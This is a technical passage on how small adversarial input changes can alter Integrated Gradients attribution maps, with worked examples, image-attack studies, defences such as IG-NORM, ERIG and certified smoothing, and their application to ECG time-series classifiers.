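In a linear model, all second derivatives are zero and only the average gradient remains. The score of value i is the value times its weight wᵢ, so an attacker with a budget of ε can change the score by at most |wᵢ|ε. In the earlier model 2a + 5b with a = 1 and b = 0, the scores are 2 and 0. With ε = 0.1, the first stays between 1.8 and 2.2 and the second between −0.5 and 0.5, so the ranking can't change. An attacker could still swap the ranks of two values whose scores are nearly equal.

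This stability comes from the model, whichever explainer is used. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that for a linear model, every explainer that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity gives the same scores, equal to the gradient times the input. For other smooth models, these explainers' scores also include a second-order remainder, which may be large.

Because of curvature, a change at one step can move the score of another, but only if the model combines the two values. If a model adds up separate curves, such as x1² + x2³, each step's score depends only on that step's value. In the three-step model F = x1·x2 + x3 at (1, 2, 0.5), the second derivative with respect to x1 and x2 is 1 and α averages 0.5, so the score of x1 changes by 0.5 per unit change in x2. With x1 fixed, raising x2 from 2 to 2.1 raises the score of x1 from 1 to 1.05.

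Softmax adds curvature when the explained output is a probability rather than a class score. If a classifier has linear class scores and only two classes, softmax multiplies all the gradients at a given point by the same factor, so the ranking of time steps is no easier to change than it is for the class scores. With three or more classes, the probability's gradient mixes the weights of several classes in proportions that depend on the input, so changing the input at one time step can affect how two other time steps rank.

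An attacker can also change many steps at once, choosing the direction of each change so that the effects on one score add up. This requires a nonlinear model, because in a linear model score i depends only on the value at step i. In a nonlinear model of a heartbeat, score i may depend on all 360 voltages.

Lundstrom and colleagues prove a limit on the total effect. Suppose |Fᵢ| never exceeds M and the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, where distance is the square root of the summed squared input changes. The score of value i then changes by at most M + rL/2 per unit of distance, where r is the width of the range allowed for xᵢ. M and rL/2 correspond to the two terms of the derivative, and the 1/2 is the average of α. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) calls an explainer robust if it has a limit of this kind.

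Such a limit can be too loose to help. If an attacker moves all 360 voltages by 0.15 millivolts each, the distance is 0.15 × √360, or about 2.8 millivolts, so the limit is about 19 times looser than for the same change to one voltage.

### What completeness leaves open

By completeness, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). If an attack leaves the model's output unchanged and the baseline stays the same, this sum cannot change. The scores of individual time steps still can, as long as the increases and decreases cancel. For a heartbeat with 360 time steps, completeness alone would allow any values for 359 of the scores, which would then determine the last one.

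Consider a series with four time steps and the model

F = x4 + 30(x1 − x2)x3

At (1, 1, 0, 1) the output is 1. The gradients with respect to x1 and x2 are 30·x3 and −30·x3, which are zero along the whole path because x3 is zero. The gradient with respect to x3 is 30(x1 − x2), which is also zero because x1 and x2 are equal, so only x4 gets a nonzero score.

If x3 rises to 0.1, the output is still 1 because x1 − x2 is still zero. This change is a tenth of the series' range of 1, which is the budget Wang and colleagues used in their experiments. But at fraction α of the path, the gradient for x1 is now 30 × 0.1α = 3α, which averages 1.5 over the path, and the gradient for x2 averages −1.5.

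| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original series | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Altered series | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | |
| Scores | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The top-ranked step changes from x4 to x1, and increasing x3 by just over 0.067 would have been enough to cause this change. The step the attacker altered still has a score of zero, so the map does not show which step they changed. Both maps also pass the usual completeness check.

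The derivative gives exactly this result. The second derivative with respect to x1 and x3 is 30, so the score of x1 changes with x3 at a rate of 1 × 30 × 0.5 = 15, and a change of 0.1 in x3 moves the score by 1.5. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the limit from Lundstrom and colleagues for this change is about 5.1, more than three times the actual movement.

Completeness doesn't limit the size of the individual scores either. The absolute scores in the example sum to 1 before the change and 4 after it, so x4's share of the total falls from 100% to 25%. On an unsigned map, x1 and x2 would look equally important, and x4 would look less important than either.

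The scores always sum to F(x) − F(0), so their derivatives with respect to xⱼ sum to Fⱼ(x), the jth component of the ordinary gradient at the input. For a confident prediction, where the probability has levelled off near 1, this gradient is close to zero and a small input change barely affects the sum. But the derivatives of the individual scores depend on second derivatives of F along the whole path, and they can still be large.

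### The first experiments on images

Ghorbani and Abid showed this effect in 2017 using 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image network, classified correctly. They compared plain gradients, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. For Integrated Gradients, they used 100 integration steps and an average image as the baseline. They rescaled the absolute values of the scores for the predicted class to sum to 1, so that only changes in their relative size would count.

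The simplest perturbation randomly moved each pixel value up or down by a fixed amount. Two attacks used gradients to choose the directions. One lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, and the other moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. Ghorbani and Abid ran each attack for 300 iterations and kept the most changed map from the iterations that still gave the original label.

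Even random changes had a large effect. For all three explainers, when the changes were 8 per pixel value, about 3% of the usual range of 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. The chosen changes had a much larger effect, and a budget of 2 was enough to alter the maps significantly.

The drop in overlap overstates the change a viewer would notice, because overlap counts exact pixels. If the highest scores move to neighbouring pixels on the same object, the overlap falls even though the map still highlights that object. Ghorbani and Abid found that random changes largely preserved the shape of the maps, but the centre-of-mass attack visibly moved the highlighted area. In another attack, they chose a target area and moved the highlight from a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

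Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three explainers to disturb with either random changes or attacks. Ghorbani and Abid show the size of its advantage over plain gradients only in plots. The derivative suggests one reason for this advantage. If the second derivatives are constant along the path, the factor α halves their effect on a score compared with gradient times input. In the four-step example, gradient times input would change from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (3, −3, 0, 1).

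Some of the measured stability may also come from the photograph and have little to do with the model. Each Integrated Gradients score includes the difference between the input and the baseline as a factor. A small perturbation hardly changes this difference, so the outlines of the photograph remain in the map however the gradients change. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* warns that explainers related to gradient times input may share its tendency to act as an edge detector.

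The effect persists in newer networks. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tested six image networks, three of them transformers, in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. For each of 100 images, they tried 50 random changes and took the largest ratio of relative change in the map to relative change in the image. This ratio ranged from 19 to 134 across the networks for Integrated Gradients and from 12 to 102 for SmoothGrad, which had the lower ratio on four of the six.

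### Copying another image's explanation

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set the attacker a harder task. The altered image had to produce one particular map, for example to make the explanation for a photograph of a dog look like that for a photograph of a cat. They searched for an altered image x* that minimised

‖h(x*) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x*) − g(x)‖²

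Here h is the attribution map, hᵗ is the target map, g is the network's output for all classes, and γ is the weight the search gives to keeping that output constant. The experiments covered six explainers, including Integrated Gradients, with 100 images per explainer on the VGG-16 network.

The altered images' maps closely resembled the targets. No predicted class changed, and for every explainer the median change in the vector of class outputs was on the order of 0.001. A less certain prediction therefore can't explain the new maps, although it might in attacks that preserve only the label.

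However, the attack set no fixed limit on how much the image could change. Dombrowski and colleagues compared the original and altered images afterwards and found the changes hardly visible. They also summed the absolute scores over the colour channels, so the attack only had to reproduce an unsigned map. They obtained comparable results on three other networks, but reported them for plain gradients, not for Integrated Gradients.

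### Curvature, ReLUs and smooth activations

Both teams explain their results by curvature. Ghorbani and Abid start from the fact that a small change δ alters the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the table of second derivatives. They then consider a model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through one curved function, S = q(w·x). The relative change in each gradient is

(w·δ) × q″(w·x) / q′(w·x)

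If the attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length 1 spread evenly over n inputs, this sum is √n, which is about 19 for a heartbeat with 360 voltages and 387 for an image with 150,000 values. Many tiny changes can therefore have a large combined effect. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and Abid found that CIFAR-10 images, which are smaller, were harder to attack.

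The one-function model doesn't fully explain Ghorbani and Abid's results. In that model, a perturbation changes the gradients for all inputs by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. After the rescaling that Ghorbani and Abid used, the gradient map would not change. To change the ranking, a network needs several units with different weights, so that a perturbation can strengthen some and weaken others.

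In such networks, a perturbation can also change the map without changing the prediction. In the one-function model, the same perturbation does the most damage to both the map and the prediction. Ghorbani and Abid used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure the angle, in a deeper network, between the direction that changed the class score fastest and the direction that changed the explanation fastest. They conclude that the two directions can be at right angles.

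Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same freedom geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map of a hill. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, as the steepest way up is perpendicular to the contour line. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient sharply while the output stays constant. For example, a step of 0.1 along a circular contour with a radius of 0.1 turns the gradient by about 57 degrees.

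A theorem limits how much the gradient, scaled to length 1, can change between two inputs on a surface where the model's output is constant. The change is at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along it. That distance can be much longer than the straight line between the inputs if the surface is folded, so two nearly identical images can have very different gradients. The theorem covers only plain gradients, whereas Integrated Gradients depends on curvature along the whole path from the baseline, including at points where the output is quite different. Because the theorem gives only an upper limit, high curvature allows a large change but does not guarantee that an attacker can find one.

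In a ReLU network, changing one time step can change another step's score because the network's slope changes at the kinks where its flat pieces meet. The second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the formula for the derivative of a score misses this effect if it leaves out the kinks. For example, let F = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), with an input of (1, 1) and a zero baseline. The unit switches on halfway along the path, and each value gets a score of 0.5. If x2 rises to 1.2, the unit switches on earlier, at about 45% of the path, and the score of x1 rises to about 0.545.

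A small input change can even make the scores jump. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1.01), x2 gets the entire output of 1.01 because it is larger along the whole path, while at (1.01, 1), x1 gets all of it. Lundstrom and colleagues warn that their limit may fail for networks with ReLUs or maximums. Sarpong and Commey list Integrated Gradients as continuous, meaning free of such jumps, but this example shows that continuity depends on the model.

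Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU, (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz)), which rounds off the kink at z = 0. The larger β is, the sharper the bend. Since max(x1, x2) equals x2 plus the ReLU of x1 − x2, we can replace the ReLU with softplus and see how much the score of x1 changes when the two values swap places:

| Function | Score of x1 at (1, 1.01) | Score of x1 at (1.01, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1.01 |
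| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

This agrees with the theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues, which limits the change to an amount proportional to β. Several defences covered later reduce curvature in this or other ways. However, smoothing also changes the model's output. With β = 1, the output at (1.01, 1) rises from 1.01 to 1.70.

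Softplus also helps the attacker. A search that follows gradients of the attribution map needs second derivatives, and the search finds only zeros in a ReLU network. Both teams therefore replaced the ReLUs with softplus during the search. They then tested the altered images on the original network, and the attacks still worked.

### Is the explainer or the network at fault?

Ghorbani and Abid argue that the fragility their attacks expose comes from the network and does not show that the explainers are broken. If the network's sensitivity changes between two nearly identical inputs, a correct gradient map has to change too. Lundstrom and colleagues likewise expect a more sensitive model to have more sensitive scores.

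The four-step example supports this reply. Setting x1 to zero leaves the output at 1 in the original series but lowers it from 1 to −2 in the altered series. The model now depends on x1 and x2, whose effects cancel, and a map that still showed only x4 would omit this dependence.

The reply is weaker for Integrated Gradients than for plain gradients, because the scores also depend on the model's behavior on scaled-down versions of the series. Suppose we multiply the term 30(x1 − x2)x3 by a switch that equals 1 while x4 is below 0.8, falls steadily to 0 at x4 = 0.9 and stays at 0 above that. For every series within the budget of 0.1, x4 is at least 0.9, so the output is x4. Setting x1 to zero then does not change the output for either series. Raising x3 to 0.1 still changes the scores from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (1.085, −1.085, 0, 1), because the term is active over the first part of the path, which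 consists of scaled-down series that nobody recorded.

Myana and colleagues propose separating justified from unjustified changes by splitting the change in a map into two parts. The first part comes from a change in how the output rises along the path, and they regard it as the change a faithful explainer should show. The second part comes from a change in how the gradients divide that rise among the inputs. In both versions of the four-step example, the output at fraction α is α before and after the perturbation, so the entire change falls into the second part. But in the first version the change reflected a real new dependence on x1, so the second part can't be dismissed as noise. Myana and colleagues also accept that the second part carries information about individual inputs.

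Training may also not determine the model's gradients. The two forecasting models described earlier agreed on all real data but had different gradients, and *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) builds on a theorem that generalises this. If a function is defined only on a thin surface within a larger space, as a classifier's behaviour on real data might be, many functions on the whole space agree with it on the surface, and their slopes at right angles to the surface can have any chosen values. For example, if x1 and x2 are equal in every real recording, x4 + 30(x1 − x2)x3 fits the training data exactly as well as x4 does, so it is questionable to call the extra term part of the model's "reasoning".

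The dispute is partly about what an explanation should describe. A map for a single input has to reflect every change in the model's behaviour, while a map for a neighbourhood of similar inputs can average over those changes. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that this averaging makes a map steadier without necessarily making it less accurate, as long as accuracy is also measured over the neighbourhood. A doctor who wants to know why a beat triggered an alarm probably wants the averaged map, since a change smaller than the recording noise should not change the medical reading.

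A removal test on the altered series can help show why the scores changed. If removing the newly highlighted steps changes the prediction much more than it did in the original series, the network has started to use them. If not, the scores probably come from elsewhere on the path, and changing the baseline or path may help more than changing the network.

### What carries over to time series

The derivative and the role of completeness apply to any table of numbers, including a time series, but the size of the effect does not carry over from images. If many tiny changes add up to cause the fragility, the scores for a heartbeat with 360 values should be less fragile than those for a photograph with 150,000, though a recording with many channels can come much closer to an image in size. Networks for time series also have sources of curvature that the early image networks lacked. An LSTM multiplies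 signals by gates that depend on the input, and a transformer multiplies values by attention weights, so both contain products like the one in the four-step example.

The zero baseline makes some attacks on an ECG harder than others. A step at 0 millivolts has a score of zero, and an attack that can change it by up to 0.15 millivolts can raise that score to at most 0.15 times the step's average gradient. With the same average gradient, a step at 1.1 millivolts on the spike has a score about seven times as large. An attacker would therefore find it easier to rearrange the scores within the QRS complex than to move the highest scores to a flat stretch, unless the gradients on the flat stretch became much larger. A different baseline would change which steps have scores that are hard to raise.

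A test for time series should measure how much of the attribution stays in a meaningful region as well as how many individual steps keep their rank. A map that shifts by two time steps within the QRS complex could lose much of its overlap with the original, although a doctor would read it the same way. But if a network takes the maximum over a whole recording with two almost equal beats, the highlight could jump from one beat to the other, as in the example with max(x1, x2).

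People are also less able to spot an attack on a time series than on an image. In the image experiments, a viewer could see that two photographs looked alike and that a highlighted cloud was no reason to recognise a truck. Löffler and colleagues point out that time series come from many kinds of sensors and often lack features that a person can pick out by eye, so even experts find it hard to judge whether an explanation is right. An ECG is a partial exception because cardiologists know its waves. For an engine recording, an altered attribution map may look as plausible as the original. The perturbation budget also has to be justified by the sensor's noise, since "hardly visible" has no clear meaning for such a signal.

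## What makes the scores harder to alter?

The scores depend on how fast the gradient changes along the path, so a defence can involve training the model so that its gradient changes less, or altering how the explainer uses the gradients. A third approach is to prove that parts of the map cannot change as long as the input stays within a certain distance of the original. Researchers have tested the explanation defences below only on images, so we don't know how well they would work for a heartbeat classifier.

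### Training against changes in the attributions

Adversarial training protects predictions. At each training step, PGD searches within the budget for the change that most increases the loss, a measure of the classifier's error on the true class. The classifier then learns from the changed input. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, extended this idea to attributions. Their objective IG-NORM minimises the average over the training data of

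ℓ(x) + λ × max ‖IG(x → x̃)‖₁, over all x̃ within the budget around x

Here ℓ is the loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty. IG(x → x̃) uses the clean input x as the baseline and divides the change in loss between x and x̃ among the input values. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute attributions.

By completeness, the signed attributions sum to ℓ(x̃) − ℓ(x). If the objective used this sum instead of the sum of absolute values, with λ = 1, it would reduce to the largest loss within the budget, which adversarial training minimises. Taking absolute values stops attributions of opposite sign from cancelling, so +3 and −3 add up to 6 rather than 0. A second objective, IG-SUM-NORM, penalises both high loss and large attributions by minimising the largest value of ℓ(x̃) + β‖IG(x → x̃)‖₁, where β is another weight.

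Chen and colleagues attacked the trained models with the method of Ghorbani and Abid, which changes the map but keeps the label. These are the results for flower photographs:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy when attacked | Top 1,000 pixels still in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| IG-NORM | 85.3% | 24.3% | 64.7% |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4% | 47.1% | 66.3% |

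Ordinary adversarial training achieved most of the gain in stability. The attacks used the gradients of the defended models, so they simulate an attacker who knows the defence.

IG-SUM-NORM lowered accuracy on the flower dataset by 4.4 percentage points. Training is also difficult, because differentiating the attributions requires second derivatives. For handwritten digits, the IG-NORM penalty was still 10 to 20 at the end of training, when the ordinary loss was about 1. Deeper networks made training unstable.

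The penalty also covers only inputs close to a training example, while a map with a zero baseline depends on scaled-down versions of the input as well. In the earlier four-step model with a switch, the extra term is inactive everywhere within the budget, so it does not affect the penalty at that series, but raising x3 still changes the map.

*Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) compares the two maps directly, by adding this penalty to the training loss:

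λ × [1 − cos(IG(x), IG(x̃))]

The cosine is 1 if the maps differ only in scale. For the two maps in the example, it is 0.55, so the penalty is 0.45λ. This method can reuse the inputs that adversarial training generates, so it doesn't need a separate search.

### A larger learning rate

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) propose a defence that needs less computation and adds no penalty. They raise the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, almost to the point where training breaks down.

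A large learning rate can help because it favours flat minima. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and a loss of ½cθ², where c is the curvature. Each update with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηc, so θ approaches the minimum only if c is below 2/η. With η = 0.1 and c = 30, every update multiplies θ by −2, and training moves away from the minimum.

This is curvature with respect to the parameters, whereas attributions depend on curvature with respect to the input. The two are related because a network multiplies its inputs by weights. For a model q(w·x), the gradient is q′x with respect to the weights and q′w with respect to the input. Keeping the weight gradient small also keeps the input gradient small, unless the weights are large compared with the input.

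Mehrpanah and colleagues extend this argument to deep networks. They assume that training has nearly converged and that a similar ratio of signals to weights does not fall as the learning rate rises. The result is an average tendency and may not hold for optimisers that adapt the learning rate during training.

In the experiments, an attacker tries to change the map's direction as much as possible. The sensitivity is roughly the distance between the original and altered maps after each is scaled to length 1. It is 0 if they point the same way and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. For Integrated Gradients (IG), it also shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has smaller images.

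| Training | Accuracy, Imagenette | Plain gradient, Imagenette | IG, Imagenette | IG, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 84% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
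| Softplus after training | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. The networks in the two softplus rows use softplus, a smoother function, instead of ReLU.

The large learning rate greatly reduced the sensitivity of plain gradients and raised accuracy. For Integrated Gradients, it halved the sensitivity on Imagenette but increased it slightly on CIFAR-10. On a third dataset, STL-10, it reduced the sensitivity from 0.15 to 0.09. Adversarial training and using softplus from the start were more dependable for Integrated Gradients on the two datasets in the table.

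Replacing ReLUs after training made the maps almost impossible to change, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is no better than random guessing among ten classes. The stability of the maps is therefore informative only if the classifier still works.

The large learning rate added almost no training time, whereas the penalty on gradient size made training about four times slower. Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation fell in between. Transformers needed a learning rate ten times smaller for the final classification layer than for the rest of the network to keep training stable.

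The attacker used the gradients of each defended model, so these tests also assume the attacker knows the defence. However, each attack took only 10 steps, and a longer search might find larger changes.

### Changing how the explainer weights gradients

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), the method that Myana and colleagues propose, leaves the classifier unchanged. Like Integrated Gradients, it follows the straight path from the baseline and divides each small change in output among the input values. The difference is in the weights:

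ERIG(i) = Σ wᵢ(k) × [F(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − F(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)], summed over the integration steps k

wᵢ(k) = exp(gᵢ(k)²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ(k)²/τ)

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th point on the path and gᵢ(k) is the gradient for value i at that point. The temperature τ controls how evenly the method spreads the attribution. A low temperature gives almost all of it to the values with the largest gradients, while a high one gives every value nearly the same share. Myana and colleagues derive the formula by finding the most even weights that keep the weighted average of the squared gradients above a chosen level.

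The weights sum to 1 at each step, so completeness holds. In the original four-step example, F = x4 + 30(x1 − x2)x3, the attacker raises x3 from 0 to 0.1. With τ = 3, the scores are:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, altered | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| ERIG, original | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| ERIG, altered | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

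The ERIG map changes by only a tenth as much, measured by the square root of the summed squared changes. But x4 still loses first place, this time falling behind both x1 and x2. A defence can greatly reduce the numerical change in a map without preserving the ranking a doctor would read from it.

The even weights also make ERIG violate the sensitivity axiom, because a value that the model never uses gets a positive weight. In the example's original series, x1, x2 and x3 have zero gradients along the whole path but still receive 0.23 each. Because all the weights are positive, no value can get a negative score if the output rises steadily along the path. A doctor then could not see which time steps counted against the predicted class.

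#### The bound on changes in the map

Myana and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the map can move. For a small input change δ, it is

‖ΔERIG‖ ≤ (L + ½Gr) × ‖δ‖ + L²Gr × ‖δ‖ / (2τ)

L is the largest slope of the model's output, G is the largest rate at which its gradient changes, and r is the distance between the baseline and the input. The first term limits the model-response part of an attribution change (how the output rises along the path), and the second limits the weight-variation part (how ERIG divides that rise). Doubling τ halves the second limit and leaves the first unchanged.

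For most deep networks, L and G are too hard to compute, so the bound does not give a usable number. The bound also requires a gradient without jumps, so it does not apply to ReLU networks unless they are smoothed. Myana and colleagues therefore chose τ by experiment and found that a value of about 3 worked well for several image networks.

Setting τ = 3 may not suit a time series, because the weights depend on the units. A voltage with a gradient of 3 per millivolt gets about 20 times the weight of one with a zero gradient. If the same recording is in microvolts, the gradient is 0.003 and the two weights are almost identical. Users would need to standardise the channels and choose τ again.

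#### Tests against an attacker who knows ERIG

Myana and colleagues tested ERIG against an attacker who knew the defence and could differentiate its scores. They ran 100 steps from each of three random starting points per image. If a change altered the predicted class, they shrank it until the class stayed the same. Across six networks, the absolute change in the map was about 1,400 to 16,000 times smaller for ERIG than for Integrated Gradients.

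Much of this difference comes from the size of the scores. Spreading a fixed total almost evenly over some 150,000 image values makes each score and its changes tiny. A fairer measure divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the image. On this measure, ERIG was 4 to 114 times as stable as Integrated Gradients.

Even these figures may not capture the worst case. For the network ViT-Base, the relative measure was higher with random changes (4.95) than under attack (4.35), because the attack was designed to maximise the angle between the maps rather than this ratio. None of the three stability measures in the attack test shows whether the ranking changes.

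ERIG's scores are stable and still rank pixels well. When the experimenters restored pixels in order of score, the predicted class's probability recovered faster with ERIG than with Integrated Gradients on all six networks. An older method that weights by squared gradients without a softmax did about as well as ERIG. ERIG takes up to about 25% longer per integration step than Integrated Gradients and requires no retraining.

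A variant of ERIG multiplies each weight by the sign of the gradient. On ResNet101, this increased the overlap between the map and the object from 0.16 to 0.25, but made the map about 50 times less stable against random changes. The variant also loses completeness, because the signed weights no longer sum to 1.

Guided Integrated Gradients instead bends the path to avoid areas with large gradients. With random changes, its relative measure was worse than the plain method's on four of the six networks. ERIG keeps the straight path from zero, so it still passes through the unrealistic intermediate series that led Jang and colleagues to develop TIMING.

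### A guarantee for part of the map

Even a strong attack cannot rule out the existence of a stronger one. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore prove that certain pixels keep their importance label under every sufficiently small change. Their method works with any explainer:

1. Add random Gaussian noise to every value of the input, with a standard deviation σ of 0.15.
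2. Compute the attribution map and label a chosen share of the pixels, such as the top 30%, "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Repeat this for 100 noisy copies of the input.
4. Certify a pixel's label if a statistical test shows that the label occurs in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies. Otherwise, abstain.

The guarantee holds for changes up to the distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the required share of copies, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.15 and p = 0.75, R is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. R is an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes across the whole input.

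The formula is based on how much two sets of noisy copies overlap, one made from the original input and one from the changed input. If a label occurs in 75% of the first set, it must occur in at least 63% of the second when the inputs are 0.05 apart, and in at least 50% when they are 0.10 apart. The label therefore remains the majority label up to a distance of 0.10. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) developed the version for many outputs at once, which abstains where no label is common enough.

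Knowing the defence does not help an attacker who stays within this distance. The remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the shares from 100 copies, and the tests have a confidence level of 99.9%. The guarantee covers only the majority labels, so the ordinary Integrated Gradients map of the original input can still change.

A distance of 0.10 is small for a heartbeat. If all 360 voltages change equally, each can change by only about 0.005 millivolts, compared with 0.15 under the earlier budget. Covering that budget would require a radius of about 2.8 millivolts. With p = 0.75, the noise would need a standard deviation of 4.2 millivolts, almost three times the full range of the example beat, and would hide the trace.

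The method also discards the size and sign of each attribution and the ranking of the important pixels. Repeating it for the top 5%, 10% and so on recovers a rough ranking. With 50 integration steps, one certified map takes 100 × 50 = 5,000 gradient computations.

Anani and colleagues could certify close to 0% of the pixels when they applied Integrated Gradients to the input, because the ranking changed too much from one noisy copy to the next. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which hides random parts of the image, did much better. Explainers were generally more stable when applied to the network's final spatial layer, but that layer gives a coarser map. Certifying windows of a heartbeat instead of single time steps might bring a similar gain, though the scores would show the doctor less precisely which part of the heartbeat mattered.

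### Why a stable map is not enough

An explainer that highlighted the QRS complex in every beat would be perfectly stable, but its map would look equally convincing for true and false alarms. Defences that aim only to keep the map unchanged could help an attacker change the label without changing the explanation. Wang and colleagues showed that such attacks can succeed on time series classifiers and concluded that stable explanations are a misleading sign of robust predictions.

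Chen and colleagues found the same gap between the two properties. On all four of their datasets, IG-NORM kept more of the top-ranked pixels in place than adversarial training did, but its predictions were less accurate under attack.

A joint check would record the prediction and the map for the same attacked series. For an attacker who wants a wrong class and a particular reference explanation, the main result would be

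joint success = share of series that get the chosen class and whose map matches the reference at least to a level c

Separate averages for the class and the map don't determine how often an attack succeeds at both on the same input. If an attack produces the chosen class for 60% of heartbeats and a matching map for 60%, it could achieve both on anywhere from 20% to 60% of heartbeats. An overlap of 60% would be much worse than 20% for a doctor who uses the map to check the label.

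The level c should reflect what a doctor would accept. One could measure how well the maps of correctly classified bundle branch block beats match the QRS complex, for example by AUPRC, and set c to a typical value. The check should also include how often the maps reach c before the attack, because if a beat's map already highlights the QRS complex, the attacker only has to preserve it.

The test must use an attack that targets the prediction and the attributions together. Wang and colleagues point out that attacks on the prediction alone tend to scatter the attributions, so testing with them could wrongly suggest that the attribution map reliably reveals an attack. Random noise also doesn't test whether an attacker can force a chosen wrong class. Their published software lets researchers attack a classifier and its explainer together. If the explainer has a defence, the attacker would also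 need to differentiate through it, as in the test of ERIG.

The check should include accuracy on clean series and a removal test, because a map that never changes could otherwise score well for stability. On attacked series, the removal test would also help show whether the highlighted steps support the wrong label.

Randomised smoothing could in principle guarantee that small input changes alter neither a classifier's prediction nor its explanation. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) already uses it to certify the predictions of time series classifiers, but not their explanations. If one certificate covered the predicted class and another covered the importance labels, both would hold for input changes up to the smaller of the two certified distances. If each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that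 either was wrong would be at most 0.2%. The guarantee would not rule out a wrong diagnosis with a misleading importance map if both were already present for the unaltered recording.
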